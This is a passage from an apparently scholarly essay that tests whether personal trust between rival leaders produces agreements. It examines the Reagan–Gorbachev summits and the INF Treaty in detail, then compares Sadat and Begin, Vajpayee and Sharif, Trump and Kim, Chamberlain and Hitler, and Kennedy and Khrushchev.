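The Asia Society has compiled a similar record of 136 conversations between American presidents and China's top leaders from February 1972 to February 2026. *What Five Decades of Summits Reveal About U.S.-China Relations* (2026) concludes from it that the meetings "rarely transform the relationship" but can make a dangerous rivalry less volatile. According to the United States Studies Centre, the same data show that the leaders met or spoke 5.6 times a year in the 2000s, 4.6 times in the 2010s and 2.5 times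 so far in the 2020s. Relations deteriorated over the same period, but the numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether the drop in contact was a cause or a result.

Moyer, Meisel and colleagues (2025), in *When heads of government and state (HOGS) fly*, introduced the first global data set of leaders' foreign visits and argued that a lack of such data had held back research on how visits affect conflict. According to the University of Denver, the data set covers leaders of more than 200 countries from 1990 to 2024. It lists only trips that took place. If researchers combined it with records of meetings that leaders cancelled because of illness or a domestic emergency, they could check whether disputes were more common after the cancelled meetings than after those that went ahead.

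That would measure the effect of meeting, not the effect of trust, and none of the studies described here separates the two. To separate them, researchers would also need to know what each leader privately thought of the other before and after they met. Even then, the selection problem could return, because leaders might have come to trust each other as their countries' interests moved closer together.

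## The Reagan–Gorbachev record, 1985 to 1989

Historians know far more about what Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev thought of each other than about most other pairs of rival leaders. They have both sides' notes of the main meetings, the leaders' letters, Reagan's diary, and records of what Gorbachev told the Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Union. They can therefore ask whether the two men came to trust each other before their governments made concessions or only afterwards. Much of this material comes from the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, where Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton edited the summit transcripts. The Soviet General Staff's archives remain closed, so the generals' views are harder to establish.

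### A softer line before Gorbachev

Reagan changed his tone towards the Soviet Union 14 months before Gorbachev took office. In March 1983 he called it an "evil empire". On 16 January 1984 he said on television that deterrence was "not the beginning and end of our policy" and offered serious talks on reducing nuclear arms. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, officials had discussed the need for it on 19 November 1983, and Jack Matlock, the White House's Soviet specialist, began drafting it that month.

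Fear of nuclear war is one likely reason Reagan softened his tone. In early November 1983, NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its own nuclear forces on alert. Holmes, in de Posch's summary, regards the exercise as the moment Reagan realised he had to deal with Soviet leaders in person. On 18 November Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that someone should tell them nobody in Washington intended it. But much of the intelligence about Soviet alarm reached him only in 1984, and he had other reasons to soften his tone. New American missiles were arriving in Western Europe, the Soviet Union had walked out of the arms talks in protest, and he faced an election within a year.

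Reagan therefore had some of what Wheeler calls security dilemma sensibility before he had any relationship with Gorbachev, but it helped him little at first. He wrote in his diary that he meant the speech to counter Soviet propaganda about his insincerity, and the Soviet news agency, TASS, dismissed the speech as propaganda.

### Geneva, 1985

Reagan wrote to Gorbachev on 11 March 1985, the day the Politburo elected him, and invited him to Washington. Gorbachev accepted the idea of a meeting and suggested that the two leaders need not sign anything, in a reply included in the National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005). They met in Geneva that November. Reagan argued in the first private session that countries arm because they mistrust each other, not the reverse, and he wanted to deal with the suspicions first (US State Department, *Cold War*, 1985). Gorbachev thought the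 meeting would fail if it did nothing about the arms race.

They disagreed most about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles. Gorbachev feared that the United States could strike first and then use the shield to stop whatever missiles the Soviet Union had left. Reagan promised to share the technology. In a pool house that afternoon, Gorbachev pointed out that the United States did not believe the Soviet promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and asked why the Soviet Union should believe the promise to share. According to the record of this talk, also in the US State Department's *Cold War* (1985), Reagan remarked that he and Gorbachev "might not always be here" and then proposed putting the promise in a signed agreement.

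Both men thus raised the standard objections to personal assurances on the day they met. Gorbachev said he could understand "on a human level" how the idea of a defence had captivated Reagan, and the National Security Archive thinks he eventually saw that Reagan's commitment to it came from a horror of nuclear war and not from the interests of arms manufacturers. But he still could not know what a later president would do with a working shield, and he went on opposing it.

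Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in principle to halve their long-range nuclear arsenals and declared that "nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In his *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*, Reagan (1985) said he had spent about five hours alone with Gorbachev. He said he could not claim a meeting of minds on fundamentals, but that the two understood each other better.

The Geneva meeting also affected the next Soviet proposal. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, describe how Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had officers secretly draft a plan to abolish nuclear weapons. The plan was ready by mid-1985, but they waited for a good moment to present it. Gorbachev discovered there that Reagan wanted abolition too, and announced the plan in January 1986.

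The generals had mixed motives. They expected the United States to refuse, and thought that if it accepted, the Soviet Union would benefit from its larger conventional forces. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously, and it helped him at home by committing his own military to deep cuts. Reagan was also attracted to it, and wrote that his government would be "hard put to explain how we could turn it down". Most of his officials and allies disagreed, and his formal reply took up only the part about intermediate-range missiles.

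### Reykjavik, 1986

In September 1986 Gorbachev proposed a quick meeting, and he and Reagan met in Reykjavik the next month. American officials expected only to prepare for a later summit. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) includes a White House briefing in which officials predicted that Gorbachev would be coy. On the day of the briefing, he was telling his own staff to aim for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons.

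By the last session the two sides had exchanged drafts that would have halved their long-range nuclear weapons by the end of 1991. The American draft would also have eliminated all ballistic missiles by the end of 1996, and the Soviet draft all strategic weapons, including bombers, by the same date. According to the US State Department's *Cold War* (1986), Reagan imagined the two of them returning to Iceland ten years later, each with his country's last missile, and giving "a tremendous party for the whole world". Gorbachev reminded him of their last night in Geneva, when they had been drinking coffee on a sofa and Gorbachev had gone out and settled a dispute between their officials in fifteen minutes. He suggested that Reagan could now do the same.

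The talks broke down over where the United States could test SDI. The Soviet draft confined tests of space-based defences to laboratories for ten years. The American draft allowed any testing permitted by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which the two governments read differently. Gorbachev asked whether the Americans had left out the word "laboratories" on purpose, and Reagan confirmed that they had. Klein, writing for History.com, quotes Reagan's diary: "The price was high but I wouldn't sell."

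During the experts' overnight talks, the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told the American negotiator Paul Nitze that the American plan required "an exceptional level of trust". In Kydd's terms, the plan would have made the loss from misplaced trust enormous, because a Soviet Union that scrapped its missiles while the United States perfected a shield might never recover. Reagan asked Gorbachev to accept the plan as a personal favour, and Gorbachev answered that it was a matter of principle.

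Gorbachev's private comments after Reykjavik are hard to interpret. On the flight home he told aides that he was "even more of an optimist after Reykjavik" and that he understood the political limits on Reagan. Two days later he told the Politburo that Reagan had shown "a caveman outlook and intellectual impotence". Savranskaya and Blanton regard this as standard ideological criticism, and in the same speech he called the summit a breakthrough, a word his colleagues had warned him beforehand not to use. He had offered large concessions and come home with nothing, so even a secret record of what he told them has to be read with its audience in mind.

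By 30 October Gorbachev was willing to allow tests of missile defences in the air and on the ground, though not in space. This concession came too late, because the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran that funded rebels in Nicaragua, was about to weaken Reagan and remove some of his closest aides.

### Untying the package, February 1987

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had agreed to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe and leave British and French weapons out of the count, but only if the two sides also reached a settlement on strategic arms and SDI. He dropped that condition on 28 February 1987, although Reagan had given up nothing on SDI, and the United States presented a draft treaty on 4 March, according to a CIA chronology. There would have been no treaty in 1987 without this decision, so the argument about trust depends heavily on why Gorbachev made it.

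The best evidence is a memorandum that Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote on 25 February. As the National Security Archive (2019) summarises it, Yakovlev argued mainly that, because right-wing Republicans were strong and Iran-Contra had damaged Reagan, the Soviet Union would need a dramatic initiative to get any agreement before Reagan left office. He added that the initiative would distract Europeans from a Soviet nuclear test due the next day. Yakovlev was reporting on a visit by Henry Kissinger, Cyrus Vance and other prominent Americans, who had told Soviet officials that linking the issues made progress impossible. The Politburo agreed within a day.

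Savranskaya and Blanton think trust also contributed. Gorbachev had become less afraid of SDI, partly because Soviet scientists doubted it could work, but the confidence that grew out of the two summits was, in their view, "perhaps even more important". This is plausible, since officials do not always write down an assumption they all share. But Yakovlev's argument would have made sense even to a leader who did not trust Reagan, as long as he expected the next president to be no easier to deal with.

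### Shultz, Shevardnadze and the generals

George Shultz, the American secretary of state, and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, did much of the bargaining that followed. Shevardnadze had almost no diplomatic experience when Gorbachev appointed him in 1985 to replace Andrei Gromyko, who had held the post for 28 years. Shultz got on far better with him than with Gromyko, and the two met often.

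Shultz bargained hard despite friendly relations. In Moscow in April 1987 he pressed for the treaty to cover shorter-range missiles as well, including a new Soviet missile called the Oka. The Soviet side put the Oka's range at 400 kilometres, below the treaty's proposed limit of 500. Shevardnadze agreed in principle on 13 April, and Gorbachev confirmed it the next day. When Gorbachev complained that the Americans kept demanding concessions, Shultz replied, "I'm weeping for you." In October Gorbachev complained again, saying that Shultz's position on strategic arms was "foggy".

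The relationship mattered more in an exchange about Afghanistan, which Soviet troops had occupied since 1979. Steve Coll recounts in *Ghost Wars* (2004) that Shevardnadze told Shultz privately in September 1987 that the Soviet leadership had decided to withdraw. Shultz believed him, but kept the news from most of his colleagues for weeks because he feared they would think he had gone soft. That November Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, still wrote that Moscow was committed to protecting its clients in the Third World. Gorbachev announced the withdrawal three months later. Shultz had been right to believe Shevardnadze, but his trust did not spread to the rest of his government.

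Gorbachev had the same difficulty with his generals and went around them. Savranskaya and Blanton found that he and Shevardnadze kept Akhromeyev out of the room until they had given up the Oka. The next day's newspapers made it look as though Akhromeyev had been there all along. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". In May, Mathias Rust, a West German amateur pilot, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. Officers who kept objecting faced party discipline. The Soviet military did not have to trust Reagan, because Gorbachev was powerful enough to overrule it.

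### "Trust, but verify"

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range missiles, and the United States destroyed 677 and 169, so more than two-thirds of the 2,692 missiles destroyed were Soviet. According to the State Department history *Milestones*, it was the first treaty between the two countries that required them to destroy existing weapons instead of limiting future ones.

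Each government gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors checked the lists and watched the missiles being destroyed. They could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The inspection rights lasted 13 years.

At the signing Reagan quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", which he had learned from the American writer Suzanne Massie. Gorbachev replied that Reagan repeated it at every meeting. Critics have pointed out that someone who really trusts doesn't need to verify. The proverb describes calculative trust fairly well, but not bonded trust. Each leader trusted the other enough to sign, but wanted early warning in case that trust was misplaced.

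Caution about Soviet claims was justified. In October 1987, two months before the INF Treaty was signed, senior Soviet officials met to discuss whether to tell the Americans the Oka missile's true range. Their briefing papers put it at up to 600 kilometres and recommended not disclosing it. The missile was going to be scrapped anyway, so the secret did not endanger the United States. But Gorbachev's most celebrated concession, giving up a missile that supposedly fell outside the treaty, was smaller than the Soviet side made it appear.

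Inspection could build trust as well as substitute for it. The Soviet Union had resisted inspection for decades, but in March 1987 it proposed inspections at any time and place, which went further than the Americans wanted. By then, Soviet and American scientists had placed seismic monitors near a Soviet nuclear test site. At the Washington summit, Akhromeyev offered to let inspectors count the bombs on each bomber, and Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that." A government that intended to cheat would have had more to lose by admitting inspectors, so the offer was a credible signal that the Soviet Union meant to comply. The National Security Archive reports that Matlock, by then the ambassador in Moscow, thought it became a symbol of the new trust between the two countries.

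### Moscow, 1988

Reagan went to Moscow at the end of May 1988. When a reporter asked whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire, he said he had been talking about another time. He and Gorbachev exchanged the documents that brought the INF Treaty into force. Relations between them had never been warmer, yet they agreed on little else of substance. Gorbachev had hoped to sign a treaty halving strategic weapons during the visit, but they still disagreed about SDI. The two countries did not sign a strategic weapons treaty until 1991.

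A smaller episode shows that Reagan's goodwill had limited influence on policy. Gorbachev handed him a draft statement that called peaceful coexistence a universal principle of international relations. Reagan said he liked it, but his advisers thought it repeated Soviet slogans from the 1970s, and on the last day he told Gorbachev he could not sign it. Gorbachev pressed him in front of both delegations, but Reagan still refused.

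### Which explanation fits the dates?

Wheeler and Holmes argue that these meetings changed what the leaders believed. They say Gorbachev could accept such unequal cuts because he had learned in person that Reagan would not attack, and Reagan could accept Gorbachev's offers because he had seen that they were sincere. The order of events partly supports them, since the abolition plan went to Gorbachev only after Geneva and the most unequal Soviet concessions came after two summits.

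Reagan also judged Gorbachev better than some experts who had not met him, as Holmes's theory would predict. In November 1987, Gates predicted that the Soviet reforms would only be a "breathing space" before another expansion of military power. But it was possible to judge Gorbachev well without meeting him. That month, analysts in the State Department's intelligence bureau, working mostly from documents, read his intentions fairly accurately, though they missed several of his offers.

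The theory is less able to explain why the Soviet side made most of the concessions. If mutual trust was the main cause, Reagan should have conceded more too. He did overrule his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who wanted to keep some of the missiles with non-nuclear warheads, but in three years he hardly changed his position on SDI, the issue Gorbachev cared about most.

Soviet economic decline can explain this imbalance. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, defence took a far larger share of the economy than in the West, and the country was cut off from the international production networks that were making its rivals richer. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that these pressures would have pushed almost any Soviet leadership towards retrenchment, and that even officials who disliked Gorbachev's ideas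 could offer no workable alternative. Akhromeyev's part in the abolition plan fits this argument.

Economic decline explains the general direction of Soviet policy better than it explains the particular steps. The economy had already been in trouble for years under Gorbachev's predecessors, yet they prepared for a long confrontation. Scrapping intermediate-range missiles saved little money, and the Oka missile was newly deployed and expensive to destroy. Decline better explains the cut of 500,000 troops that Gorbachev announced at the United Nations in December 1988, because large conventional armies were a much heavier burden.

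Other historians give most of the credit to Gorbachev himself. Policy began to change soon after he took office, and he promoted people who shared his views, such as Yakovlev and Shevardnadze. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in January 1986 that Gorbachev had recognised that "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". Gorbachev had met Reagan only once by then, and it seems more likely that he had largely reached this conviction before the summit than that he gained it there. If the summit had produced it, that would be strong evidence for Holmes. Chernyaev also gave the economy as a reason for disarming in the same entry, so Gorbachev's views and the economy are difficult to separate as explanations.

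Many of the ideas also predated Gorbachev's leadership. By the mid-1970s, General Staff studies had concluded that an army could not fight its way across a radioactive Europe. Soviet plans called for advances of 150 kilometres a day, but the studies found that even 50 was impossible. Communist doctrine required planners to assume victory, so the conclusion had little effect until a leader was willing to act on it.

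Gorbachev also learned from foreigners other than Reagan. In March 1987, Reagan's ally Margaret Thatcher told him in Moscow that Europeans felt threatened by the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and by the size of the Soviet forces still facing the West. Savranskaya and Blanton note that he repeated her explanation in later Politburo discussions. This is some of the clearest evidence in the record that a conversation gave a leader security dilemma sensibility.

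Fear of nuclear war explains Reagan's speech of January 1984 better than it explains the Soviet concessions. The explosion at the Chernobyl power station in April 1986 gave Soviet leaders a vivid picture of radioactive contamination, and Gorbachev publicly compared it to what a nuclear war would do. But he had already proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986. Chernobyl may have made him more impatient at Reykjavik, but it does not explain why he waited until February 1987 to settle for a separate treaty.

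The last explanation is that American pressure worked. In 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. In late 1983 the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Gorbachev called "a gun pressed to our temple". Four years later Moscow accepted terms that went beyond Reagan's original offer. Edward Rowny, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, recalled that by Reykjavik "six years of firmness and patience were beginning to pay off".

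The Pershings gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to want this particular treaty, and its military supported the treaty largely for that reason. But pressure alone had produced a walkout in 1983, and the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later wrote that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired". The timing of the 1987 decision also counts against crediting SDI, because Gorbachev gave way when he had become less afraid of the programme and Reagan was at his weakest.

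Their country's decline and the American Pershing missiles gave Soviet leaders reasons to seek an agreement, but Gorbachev went much further than those reasons required. The summits probably helped by convincing him that Reagan was serious and that the risks were tolerable. The dates do not support the stronger claim that trust between the two men came first and made everything else possible.

### Did trust pass to George H. W. Bush?

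Bush was unusually well placed to inherit Reagan's relationship with Gorbachev. He had been Reagan's vice-president for eight years and had first met Gorbachev in March 1985, though Gorbachev told colleagues that the conversation left a "mediocre" impression. After the Washington summit in December 1987, the two rode to the airport together with only a Soviet interpreter present. Bush warned Gorbachev to expect unpleasantness in the coming election campaign and argued that a Republican would be better able to make agreements with him. According to the National Security Archive, both later remembered the 35-minute drive as the basis for their summits.

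Soon after taking office, in February 1989, Bush ordered a review of policy towards the Soviet Union, and he did not meet Gorbachev until December. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had opposed the INF Treaty and suspected that Gorbachev's peace offers might be meant to divide NATO. According to de Posch, Holmes argues that Bush believed he would learn more about Soviet intentions from other evidence than from meeting Gorbachev.

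Gorbachev kept making concessions during this pause. He began to withdraw troops from Eastern Europe and let Poland's communists lose power after an election. In September Shevardnadze told Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, that the Soviet Union would no longer make a strategic arms treaty wait for an agreement on missile defence. That condition had wrecked the Reykjavik summit, and Gorbachev dropped it before Bush had decided whether to trust him. Perhaps the meetings with Reagan had left Gorbachev with a lasting confidence in the United States. If so, the trust that mattered by then was in the country and did not depend on a bond with its current leader.

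In July 1989, after a trip to Poland and Hungary, Bush proposed a meeting with Gorbachev. They met off Malta on 2 and 3 December, three weeks after the Berlin Wall fell. Wheeler acknowledged in his reply to Jervis and colleagues that any bond the two leaders formed there was only partial.

Holmes credits the Malta summit and later meetings with much of the timing and outcome of German reunification, which brought a united Germany into NATO in 1990. Savranskaya and Blanton argue more modestly that the summits helped prevent a superpower clash during a turbulent period. Their claim is easier to defend, because by 1990 the Soviet Union badly needed West German loans and had few ways to stop reunification short of force.

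Bush did inherit the INF Treaty. American inspectors kept visiting Soviet missile sites throughout his policy review, whatever he and Scowcroft thought of Gorbachev's intentions.

### What one well-documented case can establish

This one case is enough to show that leaders can make serious conciliatory moves without bonded trust. Reagan offered talks before he had a Soviet partner he trusted, and Gorbachev made large concessions in 1989 without a close relationship with Bush. The case also shows that some of the processes the theories describe do occur. Gorbachev learned at Geneva that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and this helped turn a secret staff plan into a public proposal.

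Good records cannot show what would have happened with different people in charge, for example if Gromyko had stayed in office or the president had refused to meet Gorbachev. Soviet decline, Gorbachev's rise, the American missile deployments and the summits all fell within a few years, so their effects are hard to separate. Scholars also tend to choose this case because it ended well. Wheeler and Holmes both used it to develop and illustrate their theories, so it cannot serve as an independent test of those theories.

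Gorbachev was also unusual in being willing and able to overrule his military, and the Soviet Union was in decline. Equally warm relations between leaders might achieve less where both governments are confident or where generals can block an agreement. To test this, researchers need to compare this case with others in which the leaders had either mutual trust or equally strong reasons to agree, but not both.

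## Other pairs of rival leaders compared

Five other pairs of rival leaders help distinguish trust from agreement, because each pair seemed at some point to have one without the other. How much we can know about the leaders' real beliefs varies considerably between pairs.

### Sadat and Begin, 1977 to 1979

Egypt and Israel had fought four wars in 30 years when Anwar Sadat flew to Jerusalem on 19 November 1977 to address the Knesset, Israel's parliament. *Sadat and the Road to Jerusalem*, an article in *International Security*, uses declassified documents to argue that he hoped to reassure Israel by responding directly to its fears. Egypt had launched a surprise attack only four years earlier, and many Israelis found it hard to believe that this was his aim. The Israeli army's chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, warned the government that the visit was a ploy (Karsh, 2017).

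Stein and Wheeler disagree about whether Israel's leaders read Sadat's visit correctly, but both could be right, because Stein is describing the leadership in general and Wheeler only the prime minister, Menachem Begin. In the exchange that Jervis and colleagues published, Stein adds that the visit made withdrawal from the Sinai, which Israel had captured in 1967, a real option for the first time. Wheeler's claim is as hard to reconcile with the theory of bonded trust as Stein's, because if Begin misread Sadat, he still signed a lasting treaty.

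Israeli notes from the Camp David summit of September 1978 give some idea of what Begin and his ministers thought Sadat intended. On 6 September Sadat read out an 11-page paper of Egyptian demands. According to notes by Elyakim Rubinstein, a delegation member, Begin told his delegation that evening that it was the most extreme document the Egyptians had ever written. But he had no doubt that Sadat meant it as an opening position, perhaps for publication in the Arab world. General Avraham Tamir did not think the Egyptians had come to Camp David to stick to it. These men were trying to work out what Sadat would settle for, which suggests they believed he wanted some kind of deal, though they did not yet know whether they could accept his terms.

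The Israeli public's trust in Sadat rose and fell with events. Just after his visit, the news agency JTA reported that Israelis believed he sincerely wanted peace. By January 1978, his complaints that Israel was not reciprocating had shaken their confidence, JTA reported. In a poll taken after Camp David, 64% trusted his sincerity, according to *Public Opinion in Israel*.

Jimmy Carter had planned to let Sadat and Begin explore their differences at Camp David before the United States proposed anything. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Draft Summary of Meetings* shows that this went badly. Carter wrote in his diary that Sadat arrived "distrustful" of Begin and convinced that Begin did not want an agreement. The three leaders met three times in two days, and Carter called one session "very, very bitter". The Israeli defence minister, Ezer Weizman, worried that these meetings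 had made things worse. The summary lists no more talks between Sadat and Begin until the last evening, after their delegations had finished the texts.

Carter dealt with each side separately and put the results into American drafts. On 13 September he spent almost eleven hours, in two sessions, revising the main text with one Israeli, Aharon Barak, and one Egyptian, Osama el-Baz. Sadat trusted Carter enough to give him three pages of concessions he was prepared to make, though they would have weakened his position if Begin had seen them. On 15 September Sadat decided to go home. He feared that if he signed an agreement with Carter and Begin did not, it would become the starting point for further Egyptian concessions. Carter persuaded him to stay. According to Carter's memoirs, he promised that if either country rejected any part of the agreement, none of the proposals would stand.

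Begin had said that his right eye would fall out before he agreed to dismantle a single Jewish settlement, but he left the decision on the Sinai settlements to the Knesset, which voted to remove them. On the last day of the Camp David summit, during a dispute over an American letter about Jerusalem, Carter brought Begin photographs inscribed to Begin's grandchildren. The US State Department records that Begin was moved.

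de Posch reports that Holmes counts Camp David as a success for face-to-face diplomacy. In his view, the direct meetings failed because they dwelt on past hatreds, but each side came to understand the other's intentions through Carter. This fits the record fairly well, but it weakens the case for rivals meeting in person. If a mediator can carry the necessary information back and forth in drafts, they don't need to see each other's faces.

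Egypt and Israel also had strong reasons to settle. Rubinowicz and Steinberg (2023) point to the 1973 war, which brought heavy losses and ended in stalemate, and to the limited agreements of 1974 and 1975 to separate the two armies. The March 1979 treaty kept most Egyptian forces out of much of the Sinai and provided for outside observers. It survived Sadat's assassination in 1981 and decades of cool relations. In a survey reported in the Middle East Forum's *Israeli Attitudes toward Egypt 40 Years after Sadat's Visit*, 81% of Israelis thought the treaty helped their country's security, though 51% thought Israel had conceded too much.

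There is less direct evidence of Sadat's beliefs than of Begin's. Much of it comes from Carter, who was fond of Sadat and wrote in his diary that Begin was unreasonable.

### Vajpayee and Sharif, 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following February, Atal Bihari Vajpayee rode a bus across the border to Lahore, where he and Nawaz Sharif promised to reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised use of these weapons. Their officials agreed to give notice of missile tests. By most accounts, Pakistan's army was already preparing to seize mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India discovered the intruders in May, and the two armies fought until July, when Sharif agreed under American pressure to withdraw. Pervez Musharraf, the army chief, overthrew him in October.

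Wheeler treats this as a case of real trust that did not extend to Pakistan's army, but that interpretation depends on what Sharif knew. Musharraf later said he had briefed Sharif on the operation, while Sharif denied that the army had told him its plans. In 2024 Sharif said that Pakistan had violated the Lahore agreement and that it was "our fault", but this does not settle what he knew in 1999. If he did know about the operation, Vajpayee trusted a man who was deceiving him. Wheeler's account also draws partly on interviews, and people may remember a friendship differently after it has ended in war.

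India later had more success with Musharraf, though it had strong reason to distrust him. In November 2003, with Vajpayee still prime minister and Musharraf now president, the two armies began a ceasefire along the Line of Control in Kashmir. In 2005, after Vajpayee had left office, the two governments turned the Lahore promise about missile tests into a formal agreement. Musharraf, unlike Sharif, could speak for his army, which may have mattered more than how either man felt about India.

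### Trump and Kim since 2018

Shortly before Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un first met, Wheeler wrote on OUPblog that each held a "bad faith model" of the other. He hoped they might develop some empathy in person. They met in Singapore in June 2018, in Hanoi in February 2019 and on the border between the two Koreas that June. After Singapore, Trump said he had a "very special bond" with Kim and trusted him.

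Trump also called military exercises with South Korea "very provocative" and suspended them without consulting its government or the Pentagon. Wheeler regards this as a plausible sign of security dilemma sensibility, although Trump also said it would save money. Kim refrained from nuclear and long-range missile tests, but this is weaker evidence that meeting helped, because he had announced the halt in April, before he met Trump.

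The talks broke down because Kim wanted extensive sanctions relief in return for dismantling his main nuclear complex and Trump refused, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Kim-Trump Ties 'Not Bad' But It's Not Giving Up Its Nuclear Weapons*. When North Korea fired short-range missiles that May, Trump said he did not consider it a breach of trust "at all".

In 2019, Wheeler had no private letters to check the leaders' words against, but many have since become public. The journalist Bob Woodward obtained 25 of them for a book, and CNN (2020) quotes one in which Kim, addressing Trump as "Your Excellency", fondly recalls holding his hand. Letters written to win someone over are poor evidence of how the writer feels, and 38 North's *Gentlemen Apparently Do Read Other Gentlemen's Mail* (2020) warns against taking such language literally. It interprets Kim's praise for Trump's "great decisiveness"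 as a request to consider North Korean proposals even if his advisers objected.

Kim's letter of 5 August 2019 is more revealing because it is a complaint. Cheong explains in *Kim Jong-un's Two Uses of "Idiot" in Final Letter to Trump* that Trump had promised at the border to cancel the August exercises, but his national security adviser, John Bolton, agreed with a South Korean official in July to go ahead with them. Kim asked "what am I to explain to my people about what has changed", and objected to being made to look like an idiot who gives "without getting anything in return".

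Wheeler had said his theory would be in trouble if either leader was still calculating the risk of betrayal. The letter suggests that Kim was at least keeping track of what each side had given, and that he had learned not to rely on Trump to stop the exercises. He may have exaggerated his grievance to get better terms, but he still seems to have been calculating the risk of betrayal. Stein presents the case as evidence that bonded trust is not enough for agreement, but it is a poor test of that claim if no such trust existed. The case does count against Trump's expectation that good personal chemistry would bring a deal.

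The friendly tone has continued since the negotiations ended. DW's *North Korea says US should abandon denuclearization push* reported that in July 2025 Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, called the leaders' relationship "not bad" but said that using it to pursue denuclearisation would be "nothing but a mockery". Trump raised the idea of another meeting before he travelled to China in November 2026, but none took place. "The relationship is there, but we didn't meet," he told NBC, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says he will meet with N.Korea's Kim Jong Un* (2026).

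Days later, Kim called for more nuclear weapons (PBS News, *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*, 2026). He then made a state visit to China. O'Carroll (2026), in *In China, Kim Jong Un showed he can strengthen ties*, took the visit as a sign that Kim can keep good relations with his powerful friends while expanding his arsenal.

Cole (2026) writes in *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening* that the United States offers no concessions without full denuclearisation, while Kim insists that Washington first accept North Korea as a nuclear state. Even complete trust between the two men might not close that gap, because Kim would be giving up his main defence for a promise that Trump's successors would have to keep.

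### Chamberlain and Hitler, 1938

Historians have both private evidence that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, trusted Hitler and documents that reveal Hitler's plans. Chamberlain flew to Germany on 15 September 1938 to discuss Hitler's claim to the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Four days later he wrote to his sister Ida that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but thought he was "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". He also passed on reports from people around Hitler that he himself had made a good impression. Chamberlain had little reason to mislead his sister, so the letter is better evidence of his beliefs than his public statements.

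On 30 May 1938, Hitler signed a military directive that called smashing Czechoslovakia his "unalterable decision". At Munich at the end of September, Britain and France agreed to let him have the Sudetenland. He and Chamberlain then signed a statement that their peoples wished never to go to war with each other again. Three weeks later Hitler ordered his forces to prepare to take over the rest of the Czech lands, and in March 1939 they entered Prague.

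According to de Posch, Holmes argues that Chamberlain learned in person that Hitler was ruthless and would use force, but disregarded this out of narcissism and wishful thinking. The letter to Ida partly supports Holmes. But Chamberlain formed both a right and a wrong impression at the same meeting, and could not tell from Hitler's manner which to believe. If Holmes credits the right impression to the meeting and blames the wrong one on Chamberlain's personality, it is hard to see what outcome would count against his theory.

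Trust does not fully explain Chamberlain's concession either. His military advisers had told him that Britain could not save Czechoslovakia, and he went on rearming after Munich. The meetings seem mainly to have encouraged him to believe that Hitler would keep the agreement. A more suspicious prime minister might have given up the same territory and expected less in return.

### Kennedy and Khrushchev, 1961 to 1963

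When John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev met in Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev threatened to end Western rights of access to Berlin. They made no progress on banning nuclear tests, because Khrushchev would accept no more than three inspections a year and said more would amount to spying. In August East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall, and in September the Soviet Union resumed testing after a pause of almost three years.

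That same September, Khrushchev began a private correspondence with Kennedy. In his first letter he compared the world to Noah's Ark, whose passengers all needed it to stay afloat whatever they thought of one another. Kennedy replied that he liked the analogy. Despite this correspondence, Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962 while Soviet officials assured Kennedy that the weapons going there were defensive.

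American spy planes photographed the missiles in October. After nearly two weeks in which both governments feared a nuclear war, Khrushchev publicly agreed to withdraw them, and Kennedy publicly offered not to invade Cuba. On 27 October Kennedy's brother Robert had also told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months, provided Moscow kept the arrangement secret. When Dobrynin later brought a letter that put this in writing, Robert Kennedy handed it back. Khrushchev had only the president's word, but the last Jupiters were gone by April 1963.

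Khrushchev took a limited risk by relying on that promise. The Jupiters were obsolete, he would soon know whether Kennedy had removed them, and he could embarrass Kennedy by disclosing the deal. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked from Soviet records, found that he had decided to withdraw before he learned of the offer about Turkey. Kennedy did not have to take Khrushchev's withdrawal on trust either. Fidel Castro refused to let inspectors into Cuba, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of their ships for American forces to photograph and count.

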